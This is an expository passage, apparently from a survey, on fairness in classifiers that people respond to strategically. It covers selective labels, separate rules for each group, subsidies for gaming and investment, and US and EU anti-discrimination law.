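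An auditor can get some evidence about which explanation fits by comparing TPR − FPR between groups. If it is much lower in the less qualified group, differences in features may be discouraging investment, and better features could help. If it is about the same in both groups, she should look at whether investment costs differ, or whether people in each group mostly learn from one another.

### Outcomes the institution never sees

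These comparisons lack outcomes for rejected people, a problem researchers call selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that it arises when only selected patients receive the test that settles whether they have a disease.

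In the two-outcome example, the institution accepts 73% of the group when the qualification rate is 70%, but only 16% when it is 20%. It therefore learns least about the group when the group is stuck at the lower rate. It also sees no outcomes for anyone who scores below 1.69, so it cannot check whether a richer class of rules or an extra feature would identify the qualified people among them.

Statistical corrections need some variation in who gets accepted. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact results by assuming that acceptance is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features, and that everyone has some chance of being accepted, whatever their features. A strict threshold violates the second assumption. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that someone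 rejected by one decision-maker might have been accepted by another. This works for judges or loan officers who use their own judgement, but not if they all apply the same classifier.

Blattner and Nelson found two other sources of information about rejected mortgage applicants. Many had other debts, such as car loans, and the researchers could see whether they repaid those. Banks also approved more mortgages shortly before regulators examined their lending to local communities, so the researchers could see whether applicants near the margin of approval repaid their mortgages.

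Selective labels can also create a gap. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, model firms that must learn to interpret the characteristics of workers from two equally skilled groups. If the first few minority workers happen to perform poorly, firms underestimate the rest, stop hiring them and never discover the mistake. Even a slight imbalance in group sizes often produces this result. Komiyama and Noda propose subsidizing firms that hire from the underestimated group until there are enough data.

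*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which early differences in treatment correct themselves if employers learn from workers' successes but grow if they learn from failures.

Gaming makes the missing outcomes harder to fill in, because the people accepted may have altered their features. Harris, Podimata and Wu (2023), in *Strategic Apple Tasting*, consider an institution that accepts everyone for a fixed period. Nobody has a reason to game during that period, so the institution can learn how true features relate to outcomes before it starts rejecting people.

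If people respond by investing, however, accepting everyone also removes their reason to become qualified. In the two-outcome example, one round of accepting everyone, if announced in advance, would reduce the qualification rate to zero. Approving a small random share of the people the rule would reject is safer. If the share is 2%, the expected gain at the higher outcome falls from 0.641 to 0.628, and 70% of the group still invests. If it is 7%, the gain falls to 0.596, just below the cost of 0.60 that half the group faces, so the qualification rate drops to 20%.

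## Using a separate rule for each group

When no single rule suits every group, an institution can use a separate rule for each, which researchers call decoupling. For example, a university might admit members of group A who score above 70 and members of group B who score above 60. If each group has a perfect rule, decoupling brings both groups to the highest qualification rates that any rule can produce. If a group has no perfect rule, a separate rule can keep its qualification rate low when a common rule would have raised it. Decoupling is also illegal for many decisions in the United States and the European Union.

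### When each group has a perfect rule

Liu and colleagues cover this case in their Proposition 4.6. With separate rules, the institution's problem is realisable in each group, so its most profitable rule for each group is the one that classifies that group perfectly. Each group's qualification rate then reaches G(*w*), the highest any rule can produce, so no group is less qualified than under a common rule. If no common rule is perfect for every group, at least one group is more qualified under separate rules, provided that some of its members have costs between the group's expected gains from qualifying under the two rules.

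The table applies this to the earlier examples of investment.

| Example | Common rule | Separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| True thresholds 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B, reward 0.6 | A 34% and B 60%, or A 60% and B 30% | 60% in both |
| True thresholds 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, reward 0.8 | A alternates between 32% and 80%, B between 80% and 50% | 80% in both |
| Mirrored groups, reward 0.6 | 60% in one group and 30% in the other | 60% in both |
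| Mirrored groups, investment costs B 2.5 times as much | A 60% and B 12% | A 60% and B 24% |

In the first example, separate rules also raise the university's profit per applicant from at most 0.375 under a stable common rule to 0.60. When investment costs group B more than group A, separate rules double B's rate but leave it 36 percentage points below A's. They correct the mismatch between the common rule and B's features but don't lower B's costs.

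Proposition 4.6 compares qualification rates, but a group can still be worse off by another measure. In the first example, members of A have a lower average net gain under their own threshold of 0.7 than under a common threshold of 0.4.

The result also requires each group to start with some qualified members. If a group has none, the institution may reject everyone in it, whereas a common rule fitted to other groups might have given its members a reason to invest.

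Small groups benefit from separate rules even if their best rules make a few errors. A common rule with a 2% error rate soon guaranteed nothing for a group that made up a tenth of applicants. If that group has its own rule with the same error rate, at least 57% of its members end up qualified.

Decoupling can also remove errors caused by unequal gaming costs. In the example where raising a score by one unit costs 4 in group A and 10 in group B, published thresholds of 0.75 for A and 0.60 for B classify everyone correctly. But the heavier burden on qualified people shifts from B to A. With evenly spread scores, the social burden is 0.13 in A and 0.32 in B under a common threshold of 0.68, compared with 0.25 in A and 0.10 in B under the separate thresholds.

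### How a separate rule can trap a group

In the two-outcome example, a group can settle at either 20% or 70% qualified, and it reaches 70% only if the expected gain from qualifying exceeds 0.60. Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, both fit this description, but 70% of A and 20% of B are qualified at first.

A common rule based on the pooled rate of 45% has a threshold of 1.10, which makes the expected gain from qualifying 0.68 in both groups. This exceeds 0.60, so B's rate rises to 70% in the next round. With separate rules, B faces a threshold of 1.69 and an expected gain of 0.575, so its rate stays at 20%.

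| | Common rule | Separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain in A, first round | 0.680 | 0.641 |
| Expected gain in B, first round | 0.680 | 0.575 |
| Share of A misclassified, first round | 17% | 14% |
| Share of B misclassified, first round | 15% | 11% |
| Profit per applicant, first round | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Qualification rates, next round | A 70%, B 70% | A 70%, B 20% |
| Profit per applicant, next round | 0.56 | 0.32 |

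A short-sighted institution would choose the separate rules, which are more accurate for each group and more profitable in the first round. It would then never see the higher profit that the common rule leads to.

The separate rules weaken the incentive to qualify in both groups. The institution weights a group's TPR by *p* × π and its FPR by *q* × (1 − π). These weights are equal when the qualification rate π is *q*/(*p* + *q*), which is 50% in this example. Profit is then proportional to TPR − FPR, so the most profitable rule also gives people the strongest incentive. The pooled rate of 45% is closer to 50% than either group's own rate.

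Decoupling can also help a group even without a perfect rule. Suppose A starts at 30% and B at 10%. A common rule responds to the pooled rate of 20%, and both groups end up at 20%. With separate rules, A's expected gain is 0.64 and A reaches 70%, while B still ends up at 20%. In the first case, where A starts at 70% and B at 20%, the common rule raises B because A brings the pooled rate above the tipping point of about 23%. It does so unless B makes up more than about 94% of applicants.

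An institution might need a common rule only for a while. Once both groups have reached 70%, their separate rules are identical to the common one. Even if only a tenth of each group turns over in a round, one round under the common rule takes B from 20% to 25%. B's own rule would then give its members enough incentive to continue to 70%. But an institution rarely knows where the tipping point is.

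### Decoupling in simulations based on credit scores

Liu and colleagues simulated decoupling with summary statistics from the 2003 credit-score sample, in which no group has a perfect rule. They rescaled the scores, which run from 300 to 850, to a range of 0 to 1. For each race, they fitted one smooth curve, a Beta distribution, to the scores of people who repaid and another to the scores of people who defaulted.

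In the simulation, an applicant who invests always repays and has a score drawn from her group's distribution for people who repaid. An applicant who does not invest always defaults and has a score drawn from her group's distribution for people who defaulted. Investment stands for costly steps such as taking job-preparation classes or working at a stable job. The lender sees only the score and retrains as in the theoretical model.

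The data don't include the cost of becoming able to repay, so Liu and colleagues assumed it. They first spread costs evenly between 0 and 1 in every group and set the reward to 1. Each group then had only one equilibrium under separate rules. Compared with a common rule, separate rules raised the final qualification rates of white and Asian borrowers and lowered those of Black and Hispanic borrowers, in each case by less than three percentage points.

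Liu and colleagues then compared only Asian and Hispanic borrowers, with costs clustered around two values. Under separate rules, Hispanic borrowers had several stable outcomes when the clusters centred on 0.57 and 0.74, and Asian borrowers did when the clusters centred on 0.57 and 0.63. In each case, they varied the initial qualification rate and followed the cycle of response and retraining to its end. If the initial rate was too low or too high, separate rules left one of the groups with a much lower qualification rate than a common rule did.

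The simulation shows that the trap can occur with realistic score distributions, but not how common it is, because Liu and colleagues chose the two-peaked costs to produce several stable outcomes. They warn that the results are not policy recommendations and that their assumptions may not be realistic for these data. For example, the simulation assumes that people who invest would get the same scores as people who already repaid. In the same simulations, subsidies for investment generally raised the qualification rate of the group that received them.

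### The case for decoupling when people do not respond

Most of the case for decoupling, or using a separate rule for each group, comes from static classification, which assumes that the rule does not change the population. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, show that giving a classifier group membership as another feature may not be enough. Suppose high values of a feature indicate qualification in group A, while low values indicate it in group B. A linear rule can add a bonus for membership of B, but it must give the feature the same weight in both groups, so it cannot do better than guessing in both at once.

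Dwork and colleagues define the cost of coupling as the largest possible difference in error between the best single rule and the best separate rules. They prove that it is at least 25 percentage points for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size. For linear classifiers, they use a population split equally between the four combinations of group and feature value in the example above. Separate rules classify all four correctly, but any single linear rule gets at least one wrong, which is a quarter of the population. The cost of coupling describes the worst case, so real differences may be much smaller.

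Even if people do not change their behavior in response to the rule, the main objection to separate rules is that a small group may provide too little data to train its own. Dwork and colleagues therefore train each group's rule on everyone's data but give less weight to people from other groups. That weight can fall to zero once the group has enough data. They tested the method on about 45 public datasets, using an arbitrary two-valued feature in place of a protected trait. Separate rules trained this way reduced error on many datasets and increased it on fewer. When they trained each rule only on its own group's data, a single rule for everyone did significantly better on a number of datasets.

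In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) set two conditions for using separate rules, which they call rationality and envy-freeness. Rationality requires each group's rule to be at least as accurate for that group as a common rule that ignores group membership. Envy-freeness requires it to be at least as accurate for that group as any other group's rule. Both conditions concern accuracy on new cases, so meeting them on the training data is not enough.

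Their sufficient condition for sample size can require a lot of data. For example, an institution might choose among 1,000 possible rules for each of two groups and want 95% confidence. If each group's rule beats the alternatives by ten percentage points on the training data, about 46,000 people per group are enough. If the advantage is five points, the condition requires about 185,000 per group. Smaller samples may work in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

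Ustun and colleagues also developed a method that splits groups step by step and discards a split if new data show that it harms a group. They tested it on five datasets about income, sleep apnoea, lung cancer and reoffending. The version that directly minimised errors had no statistically significant violations of either condition on the test data. Fitting a separate logistic regression to every group produced violations on three of the five datasets. In the sleep apnoea data, the method was 31 percentage points more accurate for one group than the common rule. However, a test can miss harm in a small group, and the method keeps a split unless there is enough evidence against it.

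These conditions do not prevent the trap. In the two-outcome example, the separate rules satisfy both conditions, because each group's rule is more accurate for that group than the common rule or the other group's rule, but they still keep B at 20%.

Ustun and colleagues focus on settings such as medicine, where people benefit from an accurate prediction. A diagnosis also usually leaves the patient's underlying condition unchanged, so the static analysis fits better there. Loan applicants, by contrast, want to be accepted. Every member of B who meets the separate threshold of 1.69 also meets the common threshold of 1.10, and some members meet only the common one, so no applicant from B would prefer the separate rule.

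An auditor can use static tests to find out whether separate rules are more accurate today. Before recommending them for a decision that people respond to, she should also compare the expected gain from qualifying under separate rules and under a shared rule. If a separate rule lowers that gain for a group that is already less qualified, its members may invest less in qualifying in the future, even if the rule is more accurate today.

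### Legal limits in the United States

American law generally considers a separate rule for each race or sex to be disparate treatment, because the institution deliberately treats people differently based on a protected trait. This can be illegal even if the rule is more accurate or aims to help a disadvantaged group. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions policies of Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

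The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by traits such as race and sex. It has allowed special purpose credit programmes that let lenders offer credit to groups with particular needs. These programmes were among the closest lawful equivalents to a separate lending rule for each group, but the federal government has recently restricted them.

The executive order of April 2025 targeted disparate impact but left the prohibition on disparate treatment in place, so it did not make decoupling easier. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule changing how it applies the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and removed disparate impact as a basis for liability. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026)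 explains that the rule also stops for-profit lenders from using certain protected traits to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes.

The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. That same month, seven agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged special purpose credit programmes, according to Volkova (2026) in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

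The CFPB rule may not last, because on 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community development organisations in Massachusetts sued to overturn its main changes. The National Consumer Law Center represents the plaintiffs and describes the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015.

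A June 2026 Justice Department opinion would make it hard to challenge an employer's use of one rule for all groups. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) argues that disparate-impact liability covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It also treats aptitude tests and SAT scores as presumptively job-related. But Djuric (2026), in *US federal*, points out that the opinion is not binding.

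If an American lender uses one rule for all applicants and the rule misjudges one group, the lender faces less federal pressure to correct the error than it did before 2025. It also has fewer lawful ways to do so by using a separate rule for that group.

### Legal limits in the European Union

Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, while indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. A separate threshold for each ethnic group would normally raise the question of direct discrimination, for which EU law allows few exceptions. The Race Equality Directive prohibits such discrimination in employment, education, and goods and services.

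Statistical differences between groups do not necessarily justify separate rules. Insurers in the EU used to charge men and women different premiums because their average risks differed. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption that allowed this, effective December 2012.

EU law lets member states permit positive action to compensate for disadvantages, but the Court of Justice has limited it in employment. In 1995 it rejected automatic priority for equally qualified women, and in 1997 it accepted a preference that still allowed individual assessment. An employer might argue that a lower threshold for one group identifies equally qualified people, because the same score reflects more ability in that group. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument for an automatic rule.

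Data protection law adds another obstacle. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health, but does not class sex and age as sensitive. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, excludes sensitive data from assessments of consumers' creditworthiness. The EU's AI Act contains a narrow exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The exception can help an auditor measure unequal errors, but it does not override the prohibition on direct discrimination.

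### Separate rules based on other traits

Institutions can sometimes define groups without using protected traits. For example, a lender could fit one model to applicants with long credit histories and another to applicants with short ones. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) develops a method for avoiding harm to groups when sensitive attributes are unavailable.

This approach still carries legal risk if the new groups stand in for protected ones. A trap is also still possible. If few applicants with short histories can repay, a separate model may set a threshold so strict that becoming able to repay is not worthwhile for them.

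## Lowering the cost for the disadvantaged group

An institution that must use one rule for everyone can lower the costs that make the rule harder for one group to meet. It might subsidize gaming, for example by paying for drills in the format of an admissions test, or investment, for example by paying the fees of a better school. Subsidizing gaming makes a given score weaker evidence of qualification, which is a reason to raise the published threshold. If a subsidy for investment leads more people to become qualified, the same score is stronger evidence, and the institution has a reason to lower the threshold.

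### When a subsidy for gaming helps only the institution

Hu and colleagues model an institution that can pay a fixed proportion of what members of the disadvantaged group B spend on gaming. The institution chooses this proportion and the published threshold together, to minimise its errors plus a weight times its spending on the subsidy. Hu and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that the subsidy can leave some people in both groups worse off and nobody in either group better off.

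The paper's Example 1 proves this. Two groups of equal size have scores distributed uniformly from 0 to 1. The true threshold is 0.4 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Raising a score from *x* to *y* costs 8(√*y* − √*x*) + (*y* − *x*) in A and 12(√*y* − √*x*) in B. False positives and false negatives each carry a penalty of 1, and the weight on spending is 0.75.

Without a subsidy, the institution publishes a threshold of 0.398, which classifies everyone in B correctly but wrongly accepts the 12.8% of A who start between 0.272 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.546 would classify everyone in A correctly but wrongly reject 13.0% of B, so the institution slightly prefers the lower threshold.

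The institution's subsidy covers 44% of B's gaming costs. Members of B who start at 0.348 or above can now reach 0.546, so a threshold of 0.546 wrongly rejects only 4.8% of B. The institution therefore raises its threshold to 0.546. Its total penalty per applicant falls from 0.064 to 0.052, even though more than half of the new penalty is spending on the subsidy.

The table shows what happens to four applicants, with acceptance again worth 1.

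| Applicant | Truly qualified | Net gain without subsidy | Net gain with subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, starts at 0.32 | yes | 0.22 | 0 (rejected) |
| B, starts at 0.45 | yes | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| A, starts at 0.35 | no | 0.64 | 0 (rejected) |
| A, starts at 0.45 | yes | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The first applicant belongs to B, the group the subsidy was meant to help, and is one of the 7% of B's qualified members whom the institution newly rejects. The second used to get in without gaming and now has to pay 0.46 after the subsidy. People who start above 0.546 are unaffected, and unqualified members of B are rejected with or without the subsidy.

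Lower costs help members of B reach any given threshold, but they also allow the institution to publish a stricter one. In this example, the second effect is larger.

### Why holding the threshold fixed matters

The second force always wins if the institution raises its threshold just enough to keep B perfectly classified. A member of B who starts exactly at the true threshold τ then has to spend 1, with or without a subsidy. If members of B pay a fraction β of their costs, a qualified person who starts higher, at *x*, and still has to game pays

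1 − β × [*c*B(*x*) − *c*B(τ)].

The smaller β is, the more she pays. In Example 1, a member of B who starts at 0.35 pays 0.47 without a subsidy. If the institution pays 44% of B's costs and raises the threshold to 0.486, which now classifies B perfectly, she pays 0.71.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a conscientious institution can avoid the harm by classifying people in the same way after it introduces the subsidy. This has to mean keeping the same published threshold, because the calculation above shows that accepting the same members of B would still raise their costs. If the threshold stayed at 0.398, costs would fall by 44% for every qualified member of B who games, and nobody would lose. But unqualified members of B who start at 0.232 or above would also get in, so the institution would wrongly accept 6.8% of B in addition to those it wrongly accepts in A. An institution that cares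 only about its errors and its spending would have no reason to offer such a subsidy, so a government or charity might have to pay for it and insist on the fixed threshold.

A subsidy for gaming is safer if the institution already uses A's perfect threshold. In the earlier example with linear costs of 4 in A and 10 in B, suppose a subsidy covers 60% of B's costs, so that both groups pay 4. A published threshold of 0.75 is then perfect for everyone. Consider a qualified member of B who starts at 0.55:

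- If the threshold was already 0.75, she could not afford to reach it before. Now she pays 0.80, gets in and gains 0.20.
- If the threshold was 0.60, she used to pay 0.50 and gain 0.50. The higher threshold cuts her gain to 0.20.

The threshold that classifies A perfectly does not depend on B's costs. An institution that already uses it has no reason to raise it after a subsidy, as long as the subsidy does not bring B's cost of gaming below A's. An auditor can therefore check whether the current rule wrongly accepts many members of A. If it does, the institution could raise its threshold once B's costs fall.

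Theorem 2 shows that this harm can happen, not that it is common. Hu and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for flat subsidies, in which the institution pays each member's costs up to a fixed amount. Under these subsidies, both groups can be worse off on average, although some individuals gain. Two further examples in the appendix use linear costs, but their subsidies do not minimise the penalty as the paper defines it, so Example 1 is firmer evidence.

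In one of those examples, gaming leaves the institution and, on average, both groups worse off. The institution chooses its threshold so that it misjudges the same share of each group. When people can game, that share is about 9%. If nobody could, it would be 5%, and the average net gain would rise from 0.53 to 0.65 in A and from 0.49 to 0.65 in B. Replacing an easily gamed feature may therefore help B more than paying its members to game it. Money may also not be enough, since Hu and colleagues point out that the obstacles to gaming often include time, information and social access.

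The institution's choices matter in a similar way when a subsidy covers the cost of applying. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which people decide whether to apply by comparing this cost with how precise the rule is for their group, so the institution can influence who applies through its choice of rule. A subsidised group will apply only if including it does not reduce the accuracy the institution could achieve. If the rule is calibrated, a large enough subsidy guarantees that the group applies.

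### Rewriting every applicant's résumé

An employer can also directly help applicants game its classifier. Cohen and colleagues propose this for job applicants with unequal access to language models. Under their two-ticket scheme, the employer uses its own language model to rewrite every résumé. It scores the original and the rewrite, and accepts the applicant if either meets the threshold. The employer does not need to know an applicant's group, so the legal limits on separate rules for each group are less of an obstacle.

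Counting the higher score protects applicants whose résumés get worse when a model rewrites them, which happens often. Of the 520 résumés that Cohen and colleagues tested, GPT-4o raised the scores of 75%, while Mixtral-8x7B, a weaker model, did so for only half.

In their theoretical model, rewriting leaves the facts in a résumé alone and replaces its style with a random draw that depends only on the language model. Suppose a qualified applicant's original résumé would miss the threshold. The language model available to group A has an 80% chance of lifting it over, and the one available to group B has a 30% chance. If the employer's model also has an 80% chance, the applicant's chances become

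- 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% in group A, and
- 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 86% in group B.

The gap shrinks from 50 points to 10, because an applicant's own model now matters only in the 20% of cases where the employer's model fails. A second rewrite by the employer would shrink it to 2 points. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that as the number of rewrites grows, outcomes converge exponentially to a decision that does not depend on the applicant's group.

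This calculation assumes that the employer keeps its threshold where it was. The employer in this model accepts nobody unqualified, so the best score an unqualified applicant can reach determines the threshold. If the employer's language model is no better than the one group A uses, rewriting cannot raise that score, and the threshold stays the same. This removes the cause of the harm in Hu and colleagues' example. However, one of Cohen and colleagues' later theorems requires the employer's model to be *at least* as good as group A's. An employer that wants both guarantees would need a model exactly as good as the best one its applicants use, which would be hard to maintain as new models come out.

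Cohen and colleagues also simulated the scheme on real résumés for a product manager job and a user-experience designer job. Group A always used GPT-4o. The table shows the share of applicants the employer classified correctly.

| Group B's language model | Product manager, usual scheme | Product manager, two tickets | Designer, usual scheme | Designer, two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 56.3% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
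| GPT-3.5 | 54.3% | 55.1% | 62.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.4% | 56.1% | 66.2% | 67.7% |

The scheme also raised the true positive rate and narrowed the difference in that rate between the groups. Accuracy improved most when group B had no language model. It improved only slightly for the product manager job, where the employer still misclassified about 44% of applicants.

The threshold did not stay completely fixed, and in one comparison for the product manager job it rose from 84.3 to 86.1 points. It rose because some of the highest-scoring unqualified résumés came from applicants without a language model, and the employer's rewriting raised those résumés' scores too. When Cohen and colleagues randomly assigned applicants to the two groups in each trial, the threshold rose by only about half a point.

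The simulations assume that applicants can tell which version of their résumé will score higher, but real applicants do not see the employer's scores. A language model might also invent experience. Cohen and colleagues told the models not to add facts and found no inventions in the outputs they checked, but they checked only some of the outputs. An employer that rewrites résumés would become responsible for such errors.

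### Subsidies for investment

The effect of subsidizing investment is easiest to work out when a perfect common rule exists. The qualification rate is then the share of people whose cost is below the reward. If the reward is 0.6 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a subsidy that cuts every cost by a quarter raises the rate from 60% to 80%.

Liu and colleagues extend this to one group with a nearly perfect rule. If the rule errs on at most 2% of people, and the reward and costs are the same, cutting every cost by a tenth guarantees that the group ends up at least as qualified as at any equilibrium before the subsidy. This holds for any starting rate between 20% and 80%.

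If scores overlap, a small subsidy can have a much larger effect. In the two-outcome example, a group is stuck at a qualification rate of 20% because half its members face a cost of 0.60, just above the expected gain of 0.575 from qualifying. A subsidy that cuts their cost to 0.55 makes investing worthwhile for them, and the rate rises to 70%.

The subsidy can also be temporary. At a rate of 70%, the expected gain exceeds the original cost of 0.60, so people keep investing after the subsidy ends. As with a temporary common rule, one round is enough to pass the tipping point, even if only a tenth of the group is replaced during it.

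A slightly smaller subsidy that cut the cost only to 0.58 would leave the group at 20%, because investing would still not be worthwhile at the current rule. A pilot programme with too small a subsidy could therefore make subsidies look useless when a slightly larger one would have worked.

### Why a better equilibrium may not be reached

Liu and colleagues' Proposition 5.2 shows that subsidizing investment creates a better equilibrium even when no rule is perfect for the group. The result applies to a single group, or to a group with its own rule, and requires that the subsidy increase the share of people whose costs fall below any given amount between 0 and 1.

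Suppose the group is at an equilibrium when the subsidy begins. The institution's rule has not changed, so neither has the expected gain, but more people now have costs below that gain. The next qualification rate is therefore higher than the current one. If everyone were qualified, the next rate would be lower, because the institution would accept everyone. If the next rate changes smoothly with the current rate, the two must be equal somewhere in between, and that point is the better equilibrium.

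The proposition does not show that the group will reach the new equilibrium. For example, the group at 20% stays there when the cost falls to 0.58, because it cannot reach the better outcome at 70%. The new equilibrium can also be unstable.

In a simulation based on credit scores, Liu and colleagues varied the average cost of investment for Black borrowers and kept it at 0.6 for the other groups. Lower costs generally raised Black borrowers' final qualification rate, under both common and separate rules. But when their average cost fell below 0.35, their final rate started to fall. At an average cost of 0.30 with separate rules, the rate went through a repeating cycle instead of settling, so the final rate reported for this case is an average over the cycle.

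A larger subsidy in the two-outcome example can produce such a cycle. Suppose it cuts the cost of 0.60 to 0.40 and lowers the cost for another 25% of the group to 0.50. When 20% of the group is qualified, the expected gain is 0.575, so 95% now invest. The institution responds by accepting almost everyone, including 68% of unqualified people. The expected gain then falls to 0.31, only the 20% with the lowest costs invest, and the cycle starts again. On average, 57.5% of the group is qualified, less than the steady 70% under the smaller subsidy.

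If the jumps in costs were smoothed slightly, there would be an equilibrium at about 87%, as Proposition 5.2 requires, but it would be unstable. If only a tenth of the group turns over each round, the rate climbs until it stays between about 85% and 88%, and the larger subsidy is better than the smaller one. A generous subsidy is therefore riskiest when a whole cohort responds to each new rule at once, as university applicants might.

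### What happens to the other group

When groups share a rule, subsidizing one can change the other's incentives. Liu and colleagues discuss this for mirrored groups. In the earlier example, investing costs members of B 2.5 times as much as members of A, and the university gains more from a true positive than it loses from a false positive. The only stable outcome in that case is A's perfect rule.

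Suppose a subsidy lowers B's costs to 1.5 times A's. There are now two stable outcomes.

| Outcome | A's qualification rate | B's qualification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the subsidy | 60% | 12% |
| After the subsidy, A's perfect rule | 60% | 20% |
| After the subsidy, B's perfect rule | 30% | 40% |

B does better than before in both outcomes, but A's rate halves if the university switches to B's rule. Liu and colleagues suggest one might still consider the new set of outcomes more equitable, because without the subsidy the university always favours A.

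The subsidy alone would not make the university switch rules, because A would still be the more qualified group under A's rule. B would gain eight points and A would lose nothing. A subsidy alone would cause a switch only if it cut B's costs to less than half of A's, which would make B the more qualified group even under A's rule. This fits the simulation, in which large subsidies for one group lowered the final qualification rates of others.

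A subsidy can even lower the qualification rate of the group that receives it. In the one-score example, the true thresholds are 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B. If the university publishes a threshold of 0.7, then 60% of A and 30% of B are qualified. A subsidy that cuts A's costs by 10% raises A's rate to 67%. So few members of A are now unqualified that the university lowers its threshold to 0.4. Many members of A can then get in without investing, and A's rate drops to 38%, while B's doubles to 60%.

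This is consistent with Proposition 5.2, which assumes the group has its own rule. But an auditor should check how a subsidy would change the common rule before predicting the subsidy's effect. If the law allows separate rules, one group's subsidy does not affect the other group in this model.

### Telling the two kinds of subsidy apart

Many real programmes, such as free preparation courses, subsidise both gaming and investment. A university has a reason to discount the higher scores of people who took a course if they do no better at university than people who started with the same ability and did not take it.

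It helps if the subsidy pays only for real improvement. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models a subsidy that lowers the cost of recourse, meaning a real improvement that would get a rejected applicant accepted, but leaves the cost of manipulation unchanged. The paper proves that larger subsidies reduce both the social cost and the difference in social cost between groups. The proof assumes that the institution does not respond to the subsidy by changing what information it reveals to applicants.

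Liu and colleagues think field research in economics supports subsidising investment. They cite a 2016 study by Chetty, Hendren and Katz of the Moving to Opportunity experiment, which examined how moving to better neighbourhoods affected children. Such a study can show whether subsidised opportunities improve people's outcomes, but it does not test whether a lender or university changes its rule in response. Most of the surprising results above depend on that response.

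Researchers could test the prediction about gaming by offering free preparation to disadvantaged applicants at some universities and not at others, then comparing how admission thresholds change. Hu and colleagues' model predicts that thresholds will stay the same or rise, and the subsidised applicants are worse off only if the rise outweighs their savings.

When a subsidy is for investment, the period after it ends may be the most informative. If the institution's rule was already nearly perfect, the qualification rate should fall back towards its old level once people have to pay the full cost again. The rate should stay high if the group had been stuck at a low rate because the rule was too strict to reward investment, as in the two-outcome example.

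## Adding fairness constraints or randomness to the classifier

An institution can change how it chooses its rule instead of lowering anyone's costs. It can add a fairness constraint, which requires a rate, such as the acceptance rate or true positive rate, to be equal or nearly equal across groups. It can also leave part of the decision to chance. Both change what people gain from gaming or investing, so rates that are equal in the training data may not stay equal once people respond.

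### Equal hiring rates and self-confirming beliefs

Economists analysed such a constraint long before computer scientists did. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models employers who choose workers for a demanding job. Workers first decide whether to invest in becoming qualified. Employers then see each worker's group and a noisy test result, and can set a different standard for each group.

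If employers believe that few members of group B are qualified, they hold B to a stricter standard. Fewer members of B then find it worthwhile to invest in qualifications, so the belief proves correct. Separate rules kept group B's qualification rate low in the same way in the two-outcome example. No single employer can break the pattern, because workers do not know which employer they will meet.

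A law requiring employers to hold both groups to the same standard would give them the same reason to invest. Coate and Loury set this remedy aside because a regulator usually sees who got the job but not the information behind the decision. They instead study a law that requires employers to give the job to the same share of each group. An auditor with access to a classifier is better placed than such a regulator to check whether both groups face the same standard.

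Raising a standard excludes some workers and also changes how many invest. If the share who get the job always falls as the standard rises, even after workers respond, two groups can get the job at equal rates only if they face the same standard. They then end up equally qualified, and the government can repeal the law requiring equal rates without the difference returning. Coate and Loury's rule of thumb is that this condition holds when the test is not very informative, or when investing is not worthwhile for the average worker even under the best incentives. Both groups could still end up at the lower qualification rate, which would leave everyone worse off.

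Otherwise, employers may comply by *patronising* B, giving the job to members of B they believe are unqualified. Coate and Loury illustrate this with a test whose result can be a pass, a fail or unclear. Only qualified workers can pass and only unqualified workers can fail. Suppose the result is unclear for 30% of qualified and 20% of unqualified workers. The job is worth 0.9 to a worker, investment costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an employer loses three times as much from an unqualified worker as it gains from a qualified one.

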